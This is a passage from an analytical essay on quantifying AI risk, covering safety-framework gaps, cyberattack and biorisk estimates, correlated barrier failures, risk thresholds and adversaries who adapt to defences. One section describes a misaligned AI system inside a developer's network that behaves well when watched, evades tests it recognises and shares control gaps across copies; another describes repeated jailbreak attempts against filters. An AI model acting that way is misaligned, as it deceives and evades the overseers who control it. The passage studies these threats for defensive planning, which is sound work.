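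Carlucci and colleagues also found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points in developers' published safety frameworks. The frameworks describe an authority to pause or restrict a deployment but don't specify who holds it. They name someone who can temporarily expand a deployment before an audit, but nobody who can shrink one. Companies may have filled these gaps privately, as the researchers acknowledge, but outsiders can't check.

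The analysis deliberately does not rank the hazards. A ranking needs data on how often each problem occurs and how much harm follows, such as how long alerts wait before someone reads them, and developers do not publish this. Estimates made without it would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". For loss of control, according to the analysis, there is also no agreed way to break the path into measurable steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature test of what a model is inclined to do. The list of hazards has limits too, since other analysts might have drawn the diagram differently and a language model suggested many of the candidate causes.

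A regulator can therefore use the findings to decide which controls to ask about, but not which to fund first. A developer with its own incident logs could use them to help decide that order.

### Putting numbers on the steps of a cyberattack

Cyberattacks are easier to quantify because they happen all the time and security firms keep records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same four factors:

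Yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first used crime data, case studies and expert review to estimate the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two tests of hacking skill. For one of the nine scenarios, they ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and estimated again. To cover all nine scenarios, they had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. They then used a computer simulation to combine the estimates and their uncertainties.

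In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the estimated harm. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. Murray and colleagues advise, with good reason, against using the exact numbers for decisions. The simulated experts often predicted much smaller effects than the human experts did, and the gap grew as the tasks got harder. The models also include only economic damage, so they leave out the deaths that an attack on a hospital or a power grid might cause.

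The structure is useful even with rough numbers because it shows where a measure acts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of attackers who usually fail to move through a large codebase once they are inside. If an AI system makes that step easy, that is the ability to test for, and the step is a promising place for a barrier.

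In an invented example, 100 gangs each attack 20 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $40 million a year. With an AI model, each gang attacks 30 times a year and succeeds 4% of the time, which raises the total to $120 million. A deployment restriction might keep the model from half the gangs, and better backups might halve the damage from each success.

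| Situation | Yearly damage | Damage averted |
|---|---|---|
| AI model available, no measures | $120 million | – |
| Restriction only | $80 million | $40 million |
| Backups only | $60 million | $60 million |
| Restriction and backups | $40 million | $80 million |

Together, the two measures avert $80 million. Adding their separate benefits would overstate this as $100 million, because some of the attacks that the restriction weakens would already do less damage under the other measure. Even if the restriction kept the model from every gang, it could avert no more than $80 million, since the gangs did $40 million of damage before they had AI. The calculation also assumes that the excluded gangs don't find another model.

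### Barriers that fail together

Developers often put several barriers on one path to harm. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates gives their joint failure rate only if the failures are independent. For example, if a filter and a human reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous requests, they both miss 1% of them only if the reviewer is just as likely to miss a request whether or not the filter missed it.

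Now suppose that a fifth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both at once, such as a request in a language that neither handles well. The shared cause accounts for 2 percentage points of each barrier's 10% failure rate, leaving 8 points of separate failures. Writing p for the failure rate and β for the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264

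or about 2.6%, more than two and a half times the naive answer. Adding barriers makes the error much worse:

| Barriers, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Adding more barriers of this kind cannot reduce the risk below 2%. With two barriers, halving the shared fraction reduces the joint failure rate to 1.8%, which is lower than adding a third barrier alone would achieve.

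Carlucci and colleagues describe how an AI company's safeguards could all weaken for the same reason, a process they call "correlated control drift". They used another technique, the functional resonance analysis method, which is used to find harm that builds up from ordinary work. In their generic company, one set of policies governs the agent's permissions, its sealed environment, the rules for reviewing its code and the monitor's settings. Over the months, staff grant exceptions and delete monitoring rules that never caught anything. The amount of code to review grows, but the review rules stay the same. Each decision is reasonable, but they all loosen control because they respond to the same pressure to get work done.

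Human review can lose its independence when the agent submits its code with an explanation, because the reviewer tends to check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code afresh. As the agent writes more of the company's tests, its mistakes may also end up in the tests that are supposed to catch them.

Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from published descriptions and have not confirmed that they occur, so the fifth in the example is only an illustration. A developer that claims a very low combined failure rate should be able to say what its barriers have in common and how it tested them together.

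### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Deliberate epidemics have almost no historical record, so estimates depend mostly on expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The respondents forecast the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

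| Condition | Median expert's forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Same influenza capability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks that bypass a model's restrictions. The law would also require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

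The safeguards lowered the forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%. That fall of 0.85 percentage points is about nine-tenths of the increase that the influenza capability caused. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, mentions the 0.4% and the 1.5% but not the 1.25%. Subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% would overstate the safeguards' effect as 1.1 points, because those two forecasts belong to different scenarios.

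Such forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. In a later exercise, forecasters overestimated how much language models would help novices. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the novices with only the internet would complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The virologists on the panel were the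 least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models.

So the experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. This casts doubt on the 1.5% forecast in particular. AI had already met its condition when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel, but the panel's median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. After learning the trial's results, the panel lowered it to 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the panels and definitions differ somewhat, but the forecasts show nothing like a fivefold increase.

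The trial has less bearing on the 1.25%, which assumes that AI does help non-experts to make a virus. It also tested models from the summer of 2025, so it doesn't measure the effect of later ones. Parry and colleagues asked the panel what it would forecast if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median forecast rose to 0.7%.

### From probabilities to deaths and dollars

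To convert the fall in risk into lives, multiply it by the number of deaths in an epidemic. The survey's definition gives a minimum of 100,000:

(0.0125 − 0.004) × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths averted per year

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses data on natural pandemics to estimate that epidemics of this kind with more than 10,000 deaths would kill 2.5 million people on average. On that estimate, the safeguards avert 21,250 expected deaths a year.

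Both results assume that the AI capability exists. If there is only a one-in-five chance that it will exist in 2028, the expected benefit from that scenario falls to a fifth, or 170 and 4,250 deaths averted. Screening DNA orders might also avert some deaths without the capability, which would add to the total. The results also assume that an epidemic would be equally deadly with and without the safeguards, and that companies and governments would carry out the measures as well as the experts imagined. Both results are for the whole package of measures, so a government can't use them to estimate what DNA screening would achieve if the AI companies did nothing.

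A planner who gives each expert equal weight should estimate a risk using the mean of their forecasts. Using the median instead assumes that it is close to the mean, but the two can differ widely. If nine experts put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 1.1%.

The same problem affects Righetti's own estimates. He considers lone attackers and multiplies the number of people able to make a dangerous virus by the chance that one of them tries, the chance that an epidemic follows and the number of deaths. He estimates that if AI gave substantial help with both the laboratory work and the planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. The 2,000 is lower than the 3,750 obtained by multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, because it is the median of his simulated results,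 which is little affected by the rare, enormous epidemics that raise the average. In the sources he compares, the average is between 1 and 4.5 million deaths, but it falls to between 0.4 and 1.1 million when epidemics with more than 100 million deaths are left out.

Righetti also shows how much one step on a path can offset another. In his model, AI makes about 11 times as many people capable of an attack but raises the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups he thinks are less likely to attempt one.

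To compare deaths with costs, Righetti values each death averted at about $8.75 million, a figure that FEMA publishes for cost-benefit analysis. At this rate, the safeguards in the survey would be worth $7.4 billion a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and $186 billion a year if each killed 2.5 million. Dividing the cost by the number of deaths averted avoids putting a price on lives. For example, a package that cost $1 billion a year and averted 850 deaths a year would cost about $1.2 million per death averted.

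The package's burdens go well beyond the developers' engineering bills. Virologists lose time when a model refuses a legitimate question, DNA suppliers have to check their customers, and researchers lose access to published weights. The survey's questions covered only risk, so its 0.85 points are a gross benefit, and someone still has to estimate these burdens before calling the package worthwhile.

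### Comparing the remaining risk with a limit

A measure that passes the cost test may still leave too much risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on estimated risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

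AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Capabilities are easier to test than risk. But a capability threshold doesn't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, and Murray and colleagues object that nobody can show the safeguards are sufficient without an estimate of risk.

Risk limits from other industries may not suit AI. In the survey's scenario with safeguards, a 0.4% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people means 10,000 expected deaths a year. Among 8 billion people, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 800,000, close to what British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. Even without the safeguards, the risk would be about 1 in 256,000, far below the regulators' "unacceptable" line. A limit on each person's risk works for neighbours of a power station, but a small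 chance of killing millions of people at once can fall well within it. A limit for AI catastrophe should directly cap the probability of very large events, and the cap should be lower for larger death tolls. Koessler and colleagues note that thresholds with several pairs of likelihood and severity are already much more common than thresholds with one.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit, since setting it means weighing benefits to one group against danger to another. They also expect that fixing the limit in advance would make it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its new model turns out to pose.

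The main objection is that the estimates are guesses, so comparing them with a limit is false precision. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative. The estimates also have wide ranges. Righetti's 1.05% has a 90% interval from 0.15% to 12.75%, and the middle half of estimates from the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues first surveyed ranged from 0.005% to 1%. If a regulator set the limit at 0.5%, either source could be used to argue that the risk was above or below it.

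Koessler and colleagues argue that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide to train or release a model. That decision implies an estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a developer turns down a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If it counts everyone's losses as its own, it is acting as though the chance of that catastrophe were below 0.2% a year. If it believes the chance is higher, it is giving other people's losses less weight than its own costs. Writing the estimate down lets outsiders ask whether the developer believes the risk is that low or is discounting other people's losses.

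Other fields with few accidents also rely on judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates for the risks of nuclear plants. Experts can also correct explicit numbers. Parry and colleagues found that their forecasters' views on biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

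This reply shows that a decision needs a number, but it doesn't make a poor estimate reliable. Koessler and colleagues themselves warn that a strict risk limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would choose a risk limit, use a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed it, and require safeguards once tests detect that capability. A developer's safety case could then rely on test results instead of a disputed probability, although the dispute would still affect where the regulator set the capability threshold.

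Rough estimates are more useful for choosing between measures, because the best choice can stay the same even if an estimate is far off. If averting a death is valued at $8.75 million, the $1 billion package has to avert about 114 deaths a year to break even. If every epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the package would have to lower the yearly risk by 0.11 percentage points, more than half of the 0.2% that the later panel forecast. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million, a cut of 0.005 points would be enough, or about a fortieth of that risk. Someone who accepts the panel's low forecast could therefore still favour the package if they expect epidemics to be large enough, and the history of natural pandemics offers at least some evidence about their size.

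## Correcting the estimate for adversaries who adapt

The calculations so far leave out how criminals and terrorists respond to defences. The hacking gangs in the earlier example keep attacking at the same rate whatever the defenders do, and a gang that loses access to one AI model never looks for another. Real attackers are adversaries, meaning they work against the defence and can adapt to it. An adversary may be a person, a group, a state or possibly an AI system. An estimate that ignores adaptation often makes a preventive measure look better than it is, and can lead a planner to choose the wrong one.

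### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Many security analysts start from a formula that resembles the one for natural hazards. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, give it as

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat here means the likelihood of an attack. Vulnerability is the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. If a port has a 10% chance of an attack each year, half of attacks succeed and a successful attack costs $200 million, the risk is $10 million a year.

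The formula is sound as a list of what has to go wrong. It becomes unreliable when a planner uses it to decide what to protect, because protecting something can change the threat as well as the vulnerability.

### When attackers change route

Suppose that attackers break into companies by tricking employees into giving up their passwords, either by email or by telephone. Email attempts succeed 50% of the time and telephone attempts 40%, and every success causes 100 units of harm. In the past, attackers used email 80% of the time. The expected harm per attempt is

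(0.8 × 0.5 × 100) + (0.2 × 0.4 × 100) = 40 + 8 = 48

A new filter then cuts the success rate of email attempts to 10%. If attackers carry on as before, the expected harm falls to 8 + 8 = 16, and the filter averts 32 units. But attackers who notice that their emails no longer work can switch to the telephone. If they all do, the expected harm is 0.4 × 100 = 40, and the filter averts only 8 units. Even a perfect email filter would avert no more than that, because attackers could still use the telephone.

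This movement to another target or method is called displacement, and it may be partial. If half of the email attackers switch and the rest keep using email, the expected harm is 28. If half switch and the rest give up, it is 24 for each attempt there would have been without the filter.

Displacement can also change which measure is best. Suppose the company can cut the two success rates by a total of 40 percentage points, divided as it likes.

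| Use of the 40 points | Email success | Telephone success | Harm if attackers keep their old habits | Harm if all take the easier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 50% | 40% | 48 | 50 |
| All on email | 10% | 40% | 16 | 40 |
| All on telephone | 50% | 0% | 40 | 50 |
| 25 on email, 15 on telephone | 25% | 25% | 25 | 25 |

If attackers take whichever route is easier, it is better to make both routes equally hard than to spend everything on email, as a planner would who expected attackers to keep their old habits. Splitting the defence works better once more than three-eighths of the email attackers would switch routes, so the planner needs only a rough idea of how many would.

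Real attackers probably fall between the last two columns. If they always took the easier route, none would have used the telephone before the filter existed. Perhaps some were better talkers than writers, or didn't know which method worked best.

For example, the United States began screening airline passengers with metal detectors in 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, compared international terrorism before and after the change and found that hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnapping, rose. Anyone who judged the detectors by hijackings alone would have overstated their benefit. The detectors may still have been well worth having, since a hijacked plane can hold hundreds of people and a kidnapping usually involves far fewer.

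McGill and colleagues cite several mathematical studies in which rational attackers likewise switch to easier targets as defenders invest. They add that attackers are more likely to choose targets they have heard of. In the earlier example, keeping an AI model from half of the gangs prevented $40 million of damage a year. If half of the excluded gangs found an equally good model elsewhere, the restriction would prevent $20 million.

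### Links between the terms

Multiplying an average threat by an average vulnerability gives the right answer only if the two are uncorrelated. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues that they are usually correlated, and he lists the formula's failure to allow for this among its basic flaws in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008).

Suppose a warehouse is guarded every other night. A burglary succeeds 90% of the time when the guard is away and 10% of the time when the guard is there, so an inspector who tests the building on random nights will estimate a 50% success rate. Burglars watch the building and try only when the guard is away, on a fifth of those nights, which is a tenth of all nights. Multiplying that tenth by the inspector's 50% predicts a successful burglary on 5% of nights. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 9%, because the burglars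 choose nights when the building is unguarded.

Cox also objects that analysts can't simply add up the risks of separate targets. If a group can carry out only one attack, for example, attacking one port means it won't attack another. And a list of risk scores doesn't show how to divide a budget, because spending may do little to protect the highest-scoring target.

Correlations can even reverse a ranking. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) invent a set of records in which some attackers are elite and the rest are ordinary. The defender can't tell the two groups apart and sees only the bottom row of this table.

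| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group succeeds about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. Attack A's overall success rate is still four times as high, but only because the elite mostly chose it, perhaps because it does more damage. Going by these overall rates, the defender strengthens the defences against attack A. If that pushes everyone to attack B and each group keeps its old success rate there, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%.

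The numbers are artificial, and the elite tried attack B only 11 times. But an AI developer could make the same mistake with its own logs. If mostly unskilled people try an attack, it may look harmless until a few skilled people start using it.

### What attackers know

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often machines such as nuclear reactors would fail. Brown and Cox argue that the method can mislead when the danger comes from people, because attackers may respond to the assessment.

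Unlike the risk that a dam will burst, the risk of an attack can change when experts rank it. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, for which the defender may have prepared, and the bottom two, which look too unlikely to succeed. The attacker picks the middle one, so the attacks at the top of the list never happen. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might copy whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. In that case, a list drawn up at random would prove just as accurate as the experts' list.

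Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, since attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox describe a group that can attack one of two targets, such as port cities. Both sides initially believe that an attack on port A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on port B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut the deaths at whichever port is attacked to 200,000.

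An attacker with no more information will choose port B, so the defender should protect port B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on port B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker turns to port A. Protecting port B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while lightly protecting both ports saves 576,000. The table extends this example and gives the expected deaths for each combination of defence and research.

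| Defence | Attacker can research neither port | Port B only | Both ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Port A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Port B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The defender may not know which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the row whose worst figure is lowest. With light protection of both ports, expected deaths never exceed 144,000, whereas with heavy protection of port B they could reach 342,000. But if the attacker turns out to know nothing, expected deaths are 60,000 higher with light protection of both ports.

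They wrongly conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both ports. Without defences, this attacker kills more people on average than an uninformed one. Research reduces the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, because the attacker sometimes learns that neither attack would work and doesn't attack. But every attack that goes ahead succeeds, whereas an uninformed attack on port B succeeds only 60% of the time.

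For AI, this matters most when attackers can practise. Someone planning to misuse a public chatbot can test a plan on it first, and someone with a copy of the model's weights can do so in private.

### Choices modelled as chance

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed a large assessment of bioterrorism. It used an event tree, a diagram that splits at each stage of an attack into the things that could happen next and gives each branch a probability. In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood describe a tree of 18 stages whose probabilities came from experts. Some branches were chance events, but others were terrorists' decisions.

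A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the assessment in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008). It objected that the tree treated deliberate decisions as random events and that the probabilities of those decisions did not depend on the consequences. The number of people a pathogen would kill therefore had no effect on how likely a simulated terrorist was to choose it. The committee also called the smallpox model's precision illusory because so little was known about its inputs. It said that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected these faults.

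Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the general approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, arguing that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time. On this view, an analyst who is unsure what a terrorist will do can express that uncertainty as a probability, just as an engineer does when unsure whether a valve will fail. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the critics' methods would work on real problems.

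Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the terrorists have, and that even a small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also cited a US programme for forecasting political crises. An evaluation of the programme found that simple models could come close to its accuracy targets by predicting that whatever was already happening would continue. Such models would miss the start and end of every conflict.

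Ezell and colleagues are right that the formula can account for adaptation in principle. In the password example, it gives the correct answer of 40 if the analyst raises the threat from telephone attacks to 100% once the filter is in place, instead of keeping the old 20%. But the formula doesn't determine how far to move the number, and experts who know less than the attacker may get it badly wrong. A probability of attack is therefore most useful when the analyst estimates it again for each defence under consideration and tries several values.

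The British government's National Risk Register plots malicious and non-malicious risks on the same chart of likelihood and impact but assesses them differently. For non-malicious risks such as floods, officials use historical data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, they judge the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of the targets. The 2023 edition looks five years ahead for non-malicious risks but only two for malicious ones, which makes sense because attackers can change their plans quickly. But a low score for intent is unreliable if the intelligence behind it is poor, and the score could rise if a new defence elsewhere leads attackers to switch targets.

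### Planning for the attacker's best reply

Another approach is to work out what the attacker would do. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) propose a defender-attacker-defender model, in which the defender invests in protection, the attacker picks an attack, and the defender then acts to limit the damage. The model treats things that neither side controls, such as how far a disease spreads, as matters of chance.

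The analyst solves the model backwards. For each possible defence, the analyst finds the attack that would do the most harm after the defender's best response, and then picks the defence for which that harm is smallest. Brown, Carlyle and Wood illustrate the method with three possible attacks. Some of their figures, before any response, are these:

| Investment | Cost | Damage from attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
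|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

If the three attacks were equally likely whatever the defender did, option 1 would cut the average damage from 10 to 7.3 and option 2 would cut it to 7. Option 1 would look like better value because it would avert more damage per unit of cost. But it does nothing about attack 1, so an attacker who sees the investment will choose attack 1 and do as much damage as before. Option 2 reduces the worst case to 8. It also funds measures that limit the damage after an attack, and dividing these between attacks 2 and 3 lowers the worst case to 6.5.

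The last step lets the model account for response measures and preparedness. For example, the attacker may consider vaccine stockpiles when choosing a disease.

All this assumes that the attacker sees the defences, picks the most damaging attack and wants exactly what the defender fears. The National Academies committee accepted that these assumptions are very conservative and considered them good management. It noted that if the attacker wants something else, the defender will do better than the model predicts. The damage will be lower, but the defender may still have spent a lot of money guarding against an attack nobody wanted to make.

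Banks, Gallego and colleagues describe a middle way in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. The analyst assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants, can do and believes, and to how carefully the attacker thinks. The analyst then solves the attacker's problem many times under different assumptions to get a probability for each attack. The analyst still has to guess, but about the attacker's aims and abilities, for which there may be some evidence. The attack probabilities also change when the defences do.

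The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. This is a relatively cheap way to find what the planners have overlooked, but somebody still has to decide which weaknesses are worth the money to fix.

### Three adversaries for AI

A misuser who wants a model's help in causing harm must get past the developer's safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get instructions for a weapon. A single attempt has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 300 differently worded attempts succeeds is 95% if the attempts are independent. A misuser who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it with others. The developer can interrupt the search by closing accounts and repairing the filter.

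A misuser who keeps failing may switch to another company's model, or to one whose weights anyone can download. How much harm a safeguard prevents therefore depends on the best model available without it, much as the value of the email filter depended on the telephone. Safeguards prevent the most harm on a model that is well ahead of the alternatives. If a developer's model is no better than a free one, safeguards can stop people from misusing that model but may not prevent much harm overall.

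Someone trying to steal a model's weights might hack the developer's network, bribe an employee or rob a competitor with weaker security. The thief will look for the easiest route, so all of them need similar protection. A single theft is enough, because a stolen copy is as hard to recall or monitor as a published one. Records of ordinary break-ins are a poor guide to this risk, since the thieves who matter most may be a few skilled teams working for a state, like the elite attackers who are not counted separately in Brown and Cox's totals.

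The third adversary is an AI system whose aims conflict with those of the people in charge. It may already be inside the developer's network, with access to the code and perhaps to descriptions of the tests and monitors. It could adapt by behaving well where it is watched and pursuing its own aims elsewhere, which is a form of displacement. If developers relax their controls because the system passes its tests, they increase the risk that they had estimated to be low. The system may also run as thousands of copies, and if one copy can find a gap in the controls, the others may be able to use it too.

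Whether such a system belongs with the other two is disputed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates security from safety by malicious intent, so it classes misaligned objectives as a safety problem, along with software bugs. But one of its comparisons suggests a better distinction. A sender can protect a message against noise by adding a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If noise garbles the text, the number no longer matches. But a forger can change the text and calculate a new checksum, so stopping the forger takes a code that depends on a secret key.

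A behavioural test that an AI system can recognise is like the checksum. It will catch a system that misbehaves by accident, but not one that adjusts its behaviour to pass. A planner can therefore treat the system as an adversary if its behaviour might change in response to the defence, without settling whether it has intentions in the human sense.

### Safety and security

People who study accidents and people who study attacks disagree about whose methods should govern AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a threat can count as one kind of hazard. In this account, safety work protects the world from a system, while security work protects the system from outside threats. Since the harms in question are mostly to the world, Khlaaf would make the analysis of attackers part of a broader safety assessment.

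This does not mean treating attacks as random faults. Khlaaf rejects methods based on random failure even for accidents in AI systems, because software fails through design flaws. Unlike a worn part, which may fail at any time, a flawed program can fail whenever the same conditions recur, and an attacker can arrange for them to recur.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, keep the two apart because they call for different calculations. With accidents, the usual aim is to choose the defence d that minimises the average loss over the situations x that are likely to arise:

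minimise over d: average over x of Loss(d, x)

With attacks, the aim is to minimise the largest loss that an adversary could cause by choosing an attack a:

minimise over d: maximum over a of Loss(d, a)

A fault that would occur by accident once in a million uses adds almost nothing to the average, but an attacker who can trigger it at will can make it happen every time.

The same safeguard can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a chatbot's ordinary users would stumble on dangerous advice 1,000 times a year, and a filter prevents 99% of these cases. Only 10 cases remain, so the filter is excellent against accidents, even if a determined attacker can get round it in an afternoon. Qi and colleagues warn against dismissing such safeguards because somebody has broken them. They also warn against assuming that a safeguard with a good record among ordinary users will protect against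 attackers.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Khlaaf's is mainly about which dangers to list, and a single list makes it less likely that two teams will both miss one. Qi and colleagues are mainly concerned with how to assess each danger, which requires different methods for safety and security. They disagree about whether security will get enough attention inside a safety framework. Medical devices give some reason to doubt that it will. Manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but Qi and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and a law requiring it followed in 2022.

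### What still holds when someone intends the harm

Much of the analysis of an accident's consequences also applies to an attack. A virus spreads the same way whether it escaped from a laboratory or a terrorist released it. But an adversary can pick the time and place, such as a crowded airport in winter, so the planner should look at the upper end of the range of consequences as well as the average.

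Another advantage of reducing consequences is that it works whichever route the attacker takes. Suppose the company in the password example keeps its most valuable files on a separate system, so that a break-in by either route does 50 units of harm instead of 100. The expected harm falls from 48 to 24 if attackers keep their old habits, and it is 25 if they all choose email, so the planner doesn't have to predict which route they will choose.

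Reducing exposure also helps against different kinds of adversary. If a waterworks takes its pump controls off the internet, a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system can no longer attack them remotely. Some may find another way in, but they will have to get physically closer or recruit someone who is already there.

Removing a dangerous capability from a model protects against both misusers and thieves. If the model actually lacks the knowledge needed to make a pathogen, no prompt will extract it, and a thief gets a less dangerous copy. But the developer may only have trained the model to withhold the knowledge, and a thief could try to train it back in. Misusers can also switch to a different model.

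McGill and colleagues' "asset-driven" analysis builds on these firmer parts. It starts by listing every plausible combination of target and attack, even without intelligence that anyone plans it. The analyst estimates the consequences and chance of success of each combination before asking which would appeal to an adversary. An analyst who begins with known enemies and their known plans is likely to miss new ones. An AI developer could similarly ask what its model would allow a capable person to do before asking who is likely to try.

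Past frequencies are less reliable here. A century of flood records helps to predict floods because rivers don't adapt to levees. The frequency of past attacks depended on the defences and tools of the time, which new barriers and AI models change. The absence of past attacks is especially weak evidence of low risk when attackers may have lacked the means. Past cases still show what attackers have been able to do.

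Adaptive adversaries undermine the assumption of independent failures most. In the earlier example, about 2.6% of dangerous requests got past both a filter and a human reviewer. That figure applies to requests that weren't chosen to evade these barriers. An adversary looks for a request that both will miss, then sends only that one. The developer needs to know how many attempts it takes to find such a request, and whether anyone would notice the search.

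For each measure, a planner can estimate the benefit twice, first assuming that attackers keep to their past behaviour and then assuming that they make their best reply. For the email filter, the benefits were 32 and 8. If a benefit of 8 is enough to justify the filter, the planner doesn't need to determine how adaptable the attackers are. If only the higher figure justifies it, whoever proposes the filter should produce evidence that attackers won't switch to the telephone.

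## Limits built into the system

Safety engineers rank the ways of making a product safe. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the source of Ziosi and colleagues' notion of risk reduction, puts inherently safe design first, guards and other protective devices second, and information for users last. The maker of an office paper shredder, for example, can make the slot too narrow for a finger, fit a switch that stops the blades when the lid comes off, or print a warning on the top. The narrow slot protects even a child who can't read, and it doesn't wear out. The switch can break, or somebody can tape it down. The warning protects only people who read it and follow it.

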